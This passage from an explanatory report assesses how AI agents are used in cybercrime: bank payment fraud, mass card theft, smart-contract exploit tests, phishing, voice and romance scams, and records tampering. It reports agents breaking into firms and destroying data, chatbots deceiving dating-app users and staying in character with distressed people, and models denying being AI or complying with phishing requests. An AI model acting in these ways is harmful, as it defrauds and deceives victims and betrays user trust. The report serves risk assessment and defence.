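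A low test score can also understate the danger, because an attacker can keep trying. When Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, it failed in seven of ten attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent with that record would succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time. Real attempts on one network aren't independent, since a failure may alert the defenders and no number of attempts will find a flaw that doesn't exist. But most criminals don't care which company they break into, so they can move on to another. The easiest victims are likely to be small organisations with old software and nobody monitoring security alerts, and AISI's simulated networks may resemble theirs quite well.

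Test budgets can also hide what an agent can do. AISI limits each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens. A state or a rich gang could afford to let it run longer.

For most criminals, cost decides whether a low success rate is good enough. Suppose an agent costs $18 an hour, like the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, spends ten hours on each company and gets into one in a hundred. Each successful break-in then costs about $18,000. A ransomware gang might pay that to get into a large company, but a thief who only wants to sell a login for a small fee would lose money. If the agent gets into one company in ten, the cost falls to $1,800, and many smaller companies become worth attacking.

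## Can an AI agent steal money from banks, firms and payment systems?

AI agents have helped criminals send unauthorised payments from Indian banks and lenders, and have copied more than a million card numbers from businesses and payment companies. Nobody has published a total for the money victims lost. Human thieves have taken far more in single thefts, including $81 million from a central bank in 2016 and about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025.

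Other banks stopped most of what the thieves tried to take from the central bank, but nobody could do the same for the exchange. How much a thief keeps depends on who can stop the money after it leaves, which differs between bank payments, cards and cryptocurrency. An attacker can also do harm without taking money, by disrupting a market or a payment system.

### Payments sent from inside a bank or firm

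In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent 35 payment orders totaling $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which holds some of Bangladesh's dollars. The orders looked genuine because they came from Bangladesh Bank's connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. The New York Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million.

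Luck played a large part in stopping the other payment orders. Some named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match made staff look more closely, and the Fed held 30 orders worth about $850 million. Of the five it had already paid, one sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka and misspelled "foundation". A bank handling the transfer questioned the spelling, and the money came back. The remaining $81 million reached Manila, where most of it disappeared through casinos. US prosecutors blame hackers working for North Korea.

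The thieves had been in Bangladesh Bank's network for about a year and their break-in succeeded completely, yet they got less than 9% of the money they requested. An AI agent would probably have spelled "foundation" correctly, so banks shouldn't count on a similar mistake next time. But people outside Bangladesh Bank made both checks, and a more careful intruder couldn't have prevented them, because the hackers could interfere only with what the staff in Dhaka saw.

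The best evidence that agents can help with this kind of theft comes from India. Indian companies must by law report cyber incidents to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. On 9 October 2026, CERT-In warned financial firms about fraudulent transfers through the systems they use to pay out money. It calls the campaign Crafty Falcon. Its updated warning in early November listed lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026).

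IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that break-ins continued after the first warning, even at some firms that had tried to fix their weaknesses. The attackers returned to firms that had left gaps, and they increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays. The Bangladesh Bank thieves had done the same ten years earlier, starting just before the Bangladeshi weekend and moving the money during a holiday in the Philippines.

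By late November the attacks had spread beyond finance to technology companies that support government payments and platforms that pay suppliers, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026). The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that in these cases the intruders tampered with business records and approvals, and the victims' legitimate systems then made the payments.

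CERT-In has not said how much money was taken or who lost it. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre (I4C) describes "multi-crore" unauthorised transactions. A crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000, so "multi-crore" means at least a few hundred thousand dollars and possibly much more.

It is also unclear how much the agents did. "AI-assisted", CERT-In's usual term, could mean that a person did nearly everything and asked a chatbot for help. But CERT-In also wrote that agents had cut the time between entry and "final impact" from days to a few hours, and that several agents worked in parallel. I4C warned that criminals were using AI agents to hack financial systems, siphon off funds and erase the evidence, as Ranjan (2026) reported in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*.

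Together, these statements only just justify the top grade, "harm documented". Two government agencies agree that agents took part in the attacks and that unauthorised payments went through. Neither has named a victim, described a theft from start to finish, or stated how much money the banks recovered. A bank's full published account of one case would strengthen the evidence more than many further warnings.

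Speed is probably the most important difference from 2016. A bank has a fair chance of noticing intruders who stay for a year, but if they need only a few hours on a Saturday, it has to stop the fraudulent payment instead.

The most valuable safeguard is an independent check on changes to the records behind a payment, such as a supplier's account number. Once an intruder has altered the firm's records, having two managers check a payment against them provides little protection. Calling the supplier on a number the firm keeps elsewhere works much better, as does delaying the first payment to a new account. CERT-In found that the attackers had benefited from weaknesses in this sort of verification and in reconciliation, the comparison of payments a firm made with those it should have made.

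These checks take time, and lenders and payment companies compete on how quickly they pay. A firm that holds every payment to a new payee for a day will annoy thousands of honest customers to stop a few thefts. If it holds only large or unusual payments, a thief can send smaller ones.

Business email compromise leads to the same kind of payment by deceiving an employee, with or without a break-in.

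### Payment cards

Stealing card numbers is an old and large business. Hackers took about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013, and the company put its own costs at $292 million before insurance. In 2025 criminals offered more than 142 million stolen card records on dark-web markets, according to Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025*. Although that was 19% fewer than the year before, the market did not seem short of cards when agents arrived.

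The first large theft by agents became public in September 2026. The security company Gambit recovered a server an attacker had used and reconstructed the campaign from the server's logs. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that one operator directed three freely available agent programs, running on models including Claude Opus 4.6 and China's DeepSeek and GLM. The agents broke into at least 27 companies, among them a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company.

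The operator typed 1,951 instructions over 260 sessions, which Gambit describes as only a few instructions per target. When the agents got in, it usually took them less than a day. The operator launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September alone.

The widely quoted $25 is the average cost of scanning a target for weaknesses, whether or not the agents then broke in. Gambit estimates that the whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000, or about $440 to $670 for each of the 27 companies broken into, not counting the operator's time. At that price, a thief can afford to attack fairly small businesses.

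More than 600,000 card records came from two of the companies, and 79% belonged to US cardholders. The total number of stolen cards may be higher. Gambit confirmed skimmers, hidden code that copies card details as customers pay, at 19 of the named victims and found them on more than 100 other websites. The agents also destroyed some victims' data while trying to clean up after themselves, which the operator may not have intended.

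On 30 November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) revealed a second theft, describing another exposed server that held 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for shops. The fullest retelling, ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), dates the agents' search for weaknesses to 17–25 November and counts 26 payment and affiliate companies among the targets. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that agents also did the final copying of the cards, so it is safer to call the campaign AI-assisted, as Paganini (2026) does in *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks*.

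The cost was again tiny. Bureau of AI's *Hackers used Strix and Cairn AI tools to breach payment providers* (2026) reports that the operator spent $230.03 on AI models, or about $9 for each of the 26 companies. ThreatRoundup puts the cost at about $3 per company. The higher figure may include other work.

Other articles report different figures from the second theft, which makes it look like several thefts. Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reports that 185,000 cards were stolen "in seconds". This figure matches the 184,965 cards for which the thief also had the security code. But the operator's work lasted nine days and involved 28 separate assessments, so "single-prompt" and "in seconds" don't describe the whole theft. iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers* is probably about the Australian cards from the same theft, since Australia was among the countries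 that had issued most of the cards.

| Number of cards | What it counts | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| More than 600,000 | Card records from two of 27 companies | Gambit's case, published in September |
| 737,793 | Different card numbers from three payment processors | SOCRadar's case, published in November |
| 185,000 | Cards with a security code | Part of SOCRadar's case |
| 93,000 | Australian cards | Probably part of SOCRadar's case |

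So there were at least two thefts, with different victims, though one person could have been behind both. Both thefts involved some of the same agent programs, and in both the operator used models from the same Chinese company through the same service. But anyone can download those programs, and CERT-In also found one of them in the Indian attacks. Neither Gambit nor SOCRadar has linked its case to a known group.

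Nobody has publicly shown that a thief spent money from any of these cards. SOCRadar had not seen its batch for sale, although the operator had arranged the data in a format that card sellers use. Only 400,250 of the 737,793 cards were unexpired, and at most 184,965 of those came with a code. As a way to steal money, the card thefts therefore count as "access documented". The loss of the data itself is well documented, and banks will pay to replace cards even if nobody misuses them.

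The two thefts together took about 1.3 million cards, less than 1% of the number criminals offered for sale in 2025, so agents have added little to the supply so far. But the two cases show that one person can obtain more than half a million cards for less than $20,000, and the supply could grow a lot if many people do the same. Fraud is less certain to grow, because criminals already have far more card numbers than they can use.

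The most important safeguard is the card issuer's check when someone tries to pay, because it works no matter who stole the number or how. In Australia, fraud on local cards reached A$913 million in 2024, or less than 80 cents for every $1,000 spent, according to AusPayNet (2025), the payments industry's own regulator.

Fraud is much worse where checks are harder to enforce. *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* (Evans and McGregor, 2026) reports that online purchases from overseas merchants make up 3% of Australian card spending but 52% of the fraud. A dollar spent this way is about 35 times as likely to be fraudulent as a dollar of other card spending. This is partly because other card spending includes in-person purchases, where a thief usually needs the card itself. Still, the difference suggests that thieves go where checks are weakest, and an AI agent could do the same.

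Shops and processors can also store less card data. Card industry rules forbid them to keep the security code once a payment has gone through, so a processor that follows the rule has no stored codes for an intruder to copy. Cardholders can do little about this themselves. SOCRadar said the thieves had not broken into any bank. They stole the card numbers and codes of 4,217 Barclays customers in Britain from companies that many of those customers had probably never heard of.

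### Bank logins

A working bank login could be worth more than a card number because it may open a whole account. In October 2026 the security startup Straiker reported that CyberCartel, a group that has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012, had started using agents running on Claude and SpaceX's Grok. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that more than 400 institutions were involved, including banks and payment apps. The group stole passwords and customer data and got into some individuals' bank accounts with little human effort.

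Tom's Hardware gives 400 as both the number of institutions the group attacked and the number it stole data from, though the second claim is much more serious. The public account also gives no figure for money taken from the accounts. This case too is "access documented", and the evidence for it comes from one company that sells security products.

CyberCartel is an unusually useful case for judging how much agents help criminals because it existed for more than a decade before it had them. According to Straiker, agents let it attack more businesses, and faster, than it could by hand. If somebody could compare its thefts in 2024 and 2026, we would learn more than we can from a new group.

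Stolen logins are also plentiful. IBTimes Australia reported that 31,000 Australian banking credentials were in circulation, and that some gangs sell subscriptions to stolen passwords for US$400 a month. The number of devices infected with password-stealing software had grown from 135,000 in 2018 to 31 million, driving prices down. An agent that steals another thousand passwords therefore gives its owner something he could buy cheaply.

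An agent could be more useful to a criminal for trying passwords he already has, since logging in to thousands of accounts to find the ones with money is tedious. The main obstacle is a bank's second check, such as a code or an approval on the customer's phone, especially when the bank repeats it before a payment to someone new. In the case SOCRadar described, the operator generated about 130 million combinations of usernames and passwords for payment and betting sites, and the surviving logs contain no successful login.

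### Cryptocurrency

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion of the cryptocurrency Ether from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft recorded until then. The FBI attributes it to North Korea. Bybit's own staff approved the transfer, which their screens showed as routine. Unlike Bangladesh Bank's payment orders, the transfer did not have to pass through another bank that might have questioned it.

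Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that about 4% of the money was frozen and more than a quarter had become untraceable. Most of the rest was still visible on public ledgers, but that did not make it easy to recover. Bybit borrowed enough to cover its customers' losses.

Victims can sometimes recover stolen cryptocurrency. In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on a smaller network called Sui. The people who run Sui's computers agreed to freeze $162 million of it, which was possible because there were few enough of them to coordinate quickly. Companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can also freeze those tokens, but nobody can freeze Ether.

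Agents have been tested most on a different kind of cryptocurrency theft, stealing from smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Anyone can use it, and often read its code, so a mistake in the rules may let a stranger withdraw other people's money. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million this way from Balancer, a trading service built on smart contracts.

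This kind of theft is the most direct way to turn access into stolen money. The thief needs no password or employee approval, and the money moves within seconds of the instruction. The work consists entirely of reading and writing code, which is what agents do best.

In December 2025 Anthropic published tests of AI agents on smart contracts, run on private copies of blockchains so that no real money moved. One set contained 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, and another contained 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The results depended heavily on which contracts the agents faced.

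| Contracts | Number | Successfully exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed between 2020 and 2025; ten models | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Robbed after March 2025; three models | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recently launched, no known flaw; two models | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The $550 million is the least useful figure for predicting future thefts, because the models may have read about many of the older thefts in their training data. The 34 later contracts avoid this problem because they were robbed after the models' training data ended, but each had a flaw that a human thief had already exploited. A criminal looking for new victims faces something like the last row, where nearly all the contracts are sound or hold too little money to be worth attacking.

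On those contracts, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476 to run and found two flaws worth $3,694 in total. That is a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw, before labor costs. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

Anthropic also calculated that the simulated takings from recent contracts had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. That trend comes from only 34 contracts, and one contract holding a lot of money can change the total a great deal, so the trend is too fragile to extend far into the future.

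OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. It contains 120 serious flaws in smart contracts, mostly from public code-auditing competitions. When agents tried to drain money from the contracts, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded about 72% of the time, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, which was released six months earlier. Agents did worse at auditing, where they had to find all the known flaws in the code. The best agent found fewer than half. OpenAI cautioned that popular contracts get far more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit.

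Theft from smart contracts by agents is therefore graded "shown in tests". All of these results are for models that are now well behind the best. Newer models are much better at exploiting ordinary software, so repeating the search through 2,849 contracts with them would probably find more. A real theft by an agent might also go unrecognised, because the blockchain records where the money went but not whether a person or an agent wrote the instruction.

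None of this tests whether an AI agent could carry out a theft like Bybit's, where the thieves had to get past a company's staff. CERT-In lists cryptocurrency exchanges among Crafty Falcon's targets, but the public accounts of its warnings do not describe any cryptocurrency theft.

Recovery is unreliable, so the most important safeguards come before the transfer. An exchange can have staff confirm large transfers on a separate device that shows the money's actual destination, and it can limit how much leaves in a day. Before putting money in a contract, developers can check it with the same kind of agent a thief would use. They can easily afford to, since GPT-5's search cost an average of $1.22 per contract.

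That advantage is greatest for new contracts. Some old contracts have code that can't be changed, and their developers may have moved on, so if the code has a flaw, anyone who finds it could steal the money.

### Disrupting markets and payment systems

People have caused very large but brief disruptions without stealing anything. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes and then regained it. Few people suffered a lasting loss, apart from those who sold at the bottom.

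Payment systems have had longer interruptions. In July 2024 ransomware hit C-Edge, a technology company that served small Indian banks, and the operator of India's retail payment systems cut the company off to protect everyone else. Nearly 300 banks temporarily lost access. These banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payments by volume, so most Indians would not have noticed.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2020 that a cyberattack that stopped one of the five most active American banks from sending payments would significantly affect 38% of the network on average. Banks use the payments they receive during the day to make their own, so if one big bank stops paying, others run short. The estimate came from a simulation and didn't depend on whether the attacker used AI.

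Indian officials became much more worried about AI in 2026. In April CERT-In warned in a "high-severity" advisory that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 could carry out multi-stage attacks without human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and said the government was talking to Anthropic and the US authorities about the risks, Outlook Business reported. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued its own advisory on AI-accelerated threats. It covers AI impersonation and human oversight of the AI that banks offer to customers, according to a summary by KPMG (2026).

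These are warnings about what agents might do and instructions for individual banks, and they are good evidence that the authorities take the danger seriously. The autumn thefts seem to bear out the April advisory, but unauthorised payments at a number of firms fall far short of a failure of the payment system.

Some warnings don't involve a criminal. In 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee suggested that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely. Apollo's chief economist also raised the fear that agents could move enough cheap deposits to weaken banks. Both mechanisms are plausible and have the grade "argued only".

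In early December, the website Security Affairs ran a headline about Ghana's central bank rationing cash as "agent swarm" attacks hit banks. The headline alone doesn't establish that agents did the damage, or whether the central bank was responding to failed payments or to frightened customers. If a full account confirms that agents caused the cash shortage, national-scale disruption would move from "argued only" to "harm documented".

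Thieves generally have little reason to disrupt payment systems, because they need them to move their money. Hostile states and ransomware gangs may want to. Disruption could also happen by accident. The agents in Gambit's case destroyed data at a shop while hiding their tracks, and the same carelessness at a large payment processor could stop thousands of shops from taking card payments.

The most important protection is being able to isolate a damaged firm quickly while everyone else can still make payments, as India's payments operator did with C-Edge. This works well for a supplier to small banks, but it is much harder with one of a country's five biggest banks or a technology company that most of them share.

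## Can an AI agent run a scam?

Scammers who persuade people to pay do not need to break into a computer, so defences against intruders do little to stop them. Most of the work is talking to victims, and AI agents can now do much of it. In April 2026, agents chatted with at least 25,000 people on a network of deceptive dating apps. But nobody has publicly documented an agent running a large investment scam from the first message to the loss of someone's savings. In most of the scams that AI companies have described, humans still pressed the victims for money.

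### The staff of a human-run scam

The biggest scam operations resemble call centres whose staff can't leave. At least 300,000 people work in them across Southeast Asia, according to estimates cited by UN News (2026), and by March 2025 traffickers had brought in people from 66 countries. Some sources put the industry's worldwide revenue at around $64 billion a year. The UN (2026) also reported torture, sexual abuse and food deprivation among trafficked workers. Survivors said border officials had helped the recruiters.

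Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, of whom 115 were low-level workers and mostly trafficking survivors. They studied romance-baiting scams, in which someone befriends or courts a victim over weeks or months and then steers him into a false investment. The work divides into three jobs:

- Finding victims: workers contact strangers in bulk and drop those who have little money, rarely reply or seem doubtful.
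- Holding conversations: the same workers write to the promising ones every day until they have won their trust.
- Collecting money: senior staff take over, press the victim to invest more, and block his attempts to withdraw.

In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims or talked to them. The other 13% included managers, money launderers and technicians, as well as the people who collected the money. An agent that could find victims and talk to them could therefore replace most of the workforce, but people would still collect the money. The percentages come from a single division, but insiders from other compounds also described handing victims over to senior staff for that step.

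### Phishing emails

By 2024, AI had roughly caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of email. In the control group, 12% clicked on a link, compared with 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 54% of those sent emails that AI had researched and written alone, and 56% of those sent AI emails that a person could correct. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between AI and the experts.

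AI also did the work faster. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues had already argued in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) that lower costs would make personalised phishing more attractive to criminals. Defenders benefit from lower costs too. In the same study, language models sometimes recognised malicious emails better than people did, though they were often slightly less accurate.

In a later test, Heiding and Lermen (2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. Nobody received human-written emails, so the result doesn't show whether AI did better or worse than a person would have. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

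Heiding and Lermen's tests of the models' safeguards are more informative. They asked six leading models of the time for phishing messages aimed at older people, using four types of request. Four of the models complied with at least one type of request at least 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help.

The newest comparison, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), tested AI emails personalised from social media posts against existing phishing samples. Participants found the AI emails less suspicious, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of personalisation, which a human expert could also provide, but more slowly.

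None of these studies measured losses, and clicking is still several steps away from losing money. One person who clicked in California, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money to a real scammer, but the bank declined the payment.

### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues also ran the closest public test of the second job. Twenty-two people, recruited largely through a university, texted two new acquaintances for seven days. They had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. One acquaintance was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models. The participants thought both acquaintances were human.

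On the last day, each acquaintance asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten participants (46%) and the person persuaded four (18%). Participants also reported trusting the agent more and sent it most of their messages. One participant called talking to the agent "almost addictive".

The study shows that an agent can keep up a friendship by text for a week. Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. I would not read the study as proof that agents beat professional scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat of violence. The two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The participants had also promised to keep talking, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger. And installing a free app is a much smaller favour than handing over savings.

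The usual safeguards did not help. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same characters and denied being AI every time they were asked. Gressel and colleagues also tested three commercial content filters on simulated scam conversations. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance scams, and those few only because of innocent remarks. Friendly messages contain nothing for a filter to flag, especially if a human colleague will ask for the money later and somewhere else. So the researchers recommend filters that follow the whole relationship.

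### Phone calls

The largest test of AI voices is a survey, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), in which 4,100 American adults listened to a scam call or read its transcript. Some calls used one of six AI voice models and others used a human voice. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The most effective call imitated a sister in distress and reached 36%, while a human voice asking for a donation reached 33%. The best AI voices rated about as well as human ones.

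These figures are stated intentions, and they combine "might" answers with "would" answers. Someone who really believed his sister was in trouble might behave quite differently from someone filling in a survey.

People can't reliably tell AI scam callers from human ones by voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on 16 short clips of scam calls, and they correctly told AI from human voices only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In the larger survey, people recognised about 70% of the AI voices but also took most of the human voices for AI, so they had become suspicious of callers in general. Telling the two apart may not matter much, because the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought it was a machine.

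Older experiments tested agents on more than conversation. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), AI callers tried to extract sensitive details that the researchers had given participants to protect, and according to Bhatti and colleagues they often succeeded. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), agents had to complete the theft as well as the call. They succeeded in 36% of attempts overall but in only 20% of those that required a bank transfer, partly because they made mistakes on the bank's website. Agents have become far better at using websites since then, so the 20% figure is out of date.

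### Asking for the money

The best evidence on the third job comes from a legal business. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used AI and human callers to chase late payments. The lender randomly assigned borrowers either to AI callers for the first five days or to human callers from the start. By the fifth day, the share of the overdue amount collected was 12 percentage points lower for the AI callers than for the human callers. People then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed further over the next 11 months.

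The AI dates from around 2021, before modern chatbots, and its clumsiness may account for much of the difference. Choi and colleagues also suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, which better models wouldn't change. Fewer borrowers promised the AI they would pay, and those who did were less likely to keep their word.

A scammer's agent can avoid this problem by posing as a person. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers. When the AI began by disclosing that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%. A criminal has little reason to disclose this, so the lender's results probably understate what a deceptive agent could collect.

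### What AI has done in real scams

Scam compounds adopted AI early as a writing tool. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI use from mid-2024 on, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate and polish their messages or to draft replies, which they pasted into the chat. Some operations were trying out AI for first contact, but nobody described a fully automated scam. The insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers cost less than AI models.

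AI companies have since published details of scams they found on their own services. The first operation in the table comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the next two from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the last from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

| Operation | What AI did | What people did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
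| Dating apps run from China | Played about three quarters of the profiles and held their conversations | Made video calls, followed users on social media, and chatted with AI's help | At least 25,000 users in two weeks; no figure for money |
| "Date Bait", a false dating service for Indonesian men | Made first contact through a chatbot, then wrote and translated messages | Pressed victims for growing payments | Hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' own account |
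| "False Witness", false law firms offering to recover stolen money | Mostly translated, and also produced advertisements and fake documents | Ran the scam | Thousands of dollars from individual victims, by the scammers' own account |
| Investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams from Cambodia | Created false identities, translated, and did office work | Ran the scams | Hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, by the scammers' own account |

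Agents ran most of the operation only in the dating apps. They used more than 4,700 invented identities and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, up to 94 per user. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Users kept conversations going by spending coins bought in the app, so nobody had to persuade them to make a bank transfer. In a few conversations, users revealed a serious illness or acute distress. The model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

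Anthropic doesn't report how much users paid, so the evidence for a scam run mostly by agents is rated "access documented", where the access is to real people rather than real accounts. Deceived users almost certainly made many purchases, and confirming just one would raise the rating to "harm documented".

In the OpenAI cases, people used AI as a tool. "Date Bait" came closest to automation, but its chatbot mainly filtered targets before passing them on. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar uses of ChatGPT, for scripts, translation and impersonation, by networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 used ChatGPT to advertise for more "chatters", with flights, meals and accommodation included. It also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some of its conversations mentioned escape attempts. AI had not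 removed the demand for forced labour, at least in that network.

A gang that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in any of these companies' reports.

In the most automated phishing campaign that Anthropic describes, a group it links to Russian state espionage had AI agents research targets, send phishing emails and watch for victims, while people mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The group stole email from at least eight organisations. Because spies want information, they can stop there, while a fraudster would still have to get paid.

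### Imitating a boss or a colleague

Faked voices and faces have caused some of the largest single losses involving AI. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 after a call imitating the voice of its German parent company's chief executive, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that lost $35 million in 2020 in a scam that used a director's cloned voice.

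The best-known case involves Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the firm's finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million). According to Hong Kong police, the criminals had recorded the video in advance, so the fakes did not have to hold a real conversation.

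People planned and ran all three frauds, so the cases aren't evidence about agents. They were business email compromise in which AI made the impersonation more convincing.

Live imitation has since become routine, but a person sits in front of the camera. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers swapped their faces during brief video calls to match a false profile. The dating-app studio still paid real people for its video calls, which suggests that an agent couldn't yet do them convincingly or that hiring people was cheaper.

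Agents can already imitate a particular person in writing. Anthropic describes a political operation, which it links to an Iranian opposition group, that used Claude to pose as a real activist. The operators had Claude copy his style from about 8,400 Telegram posts and then hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't notice. A fraudster could want to impersonate someone in the same way.

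The call-back that protects supplier payments also works against all of these disguises, but it is hard to get a junior employee to make that call when the finance chief appears to be on the screen.

### Small and foreign-language victims

Workers in scam compounds drop people with little money because they aren't worth weeks of conversation. If agents make conversation nearly free, those people become worth pursuing, and so do speakers of languages that nobody in the compound knows. Heiding and Lermen argue that AI has already removed the language barrier.

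They are probably right about language. Insiders said that ChatGPT let them approach victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Anthropic found a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic but spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria, using Claude to write in the regional dialect and translate the replies. However, "Date Bait" still employed Indonesian speakers and used ChatGPT to translate between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors.

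There is less evidence about victims targeted for small sums. One "Date Bait" victim received a demand for 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200, roughly a hundredth of the average loss that Americans report to the FBI for investment fraud. So some gangs pursue fairly small sums, at least where wages are low.

AI phone scams still make little profit. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the three most profitable AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, a system would have to make calls around the clock for 226 to 655 days to repay the cost of building it. Scam compounds don't pay American wages, so AI would save them much less, though it should keep getting cheaper.

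Sceptics reply that conversation was never the main obstacle, because a scammer still has to reach the right people, win their trust and get their money. OpenAI's findings partly support this view. The company concluded that AI-written content alone did not seem decisive in the operations it studied, and that targeted advertising was a key driver of engagement in "Date Bait". The week-long experiment seems to weaken the point about trust, at least for text messages.

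The reply is strongest on collecting the money, but mainly when the sums are large. Insiders considered the final stage too important to leave to a machine, since one mistake could waste weeks of work. A victim sending his savings abroad also gives a bank or a relative some chance to intervene. A payment of a few dollars for coins in a dating app doesn't raise the same alarm. App stores and payment processors are best placed to stop fraud that relies on small payments, but their job is difficult. The studio in Anthropic's case had more than 20 apps, built to get past the stores' reviews.

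## Can an AI agent read, change or destroy official records?

AI agents have helped intruders copy official records in bulk, including more than 300,000 identity records from one government body in North Africa. There is no well-documented public case of an agent changing a record in a way that altered someone's legal position. People have done that, usually with an official's login or signature, so the system treated the false entry as genuine.

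Records can come to harm in four ways.

| Harm | What happens | What can be done afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | An outsider takes a copy and the original stays as it was | Very little, because nobody can recall the copy |
| Altering | Someone changes or closes an existing entry | Correct the entry, once somebody notices |
| Making unavailable | Someone deletes the records, locks them or cuts off access | Restore a backup and add whatever happened in the meantime |
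| False filing | Someone submits a false entry through the normal procedure | Cancel the entry and anything officials issued because of it |

### How a register protects itself

A register is an official list whose entries have legal force. According to the law firm Kinstellar's *Ransomware attack on Slovakia’s Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025), a person buying a house in Slovakia becomes its owner only when the register lists them as the owner, and even a false entry is legally presumed correct until someone proves otherwise.

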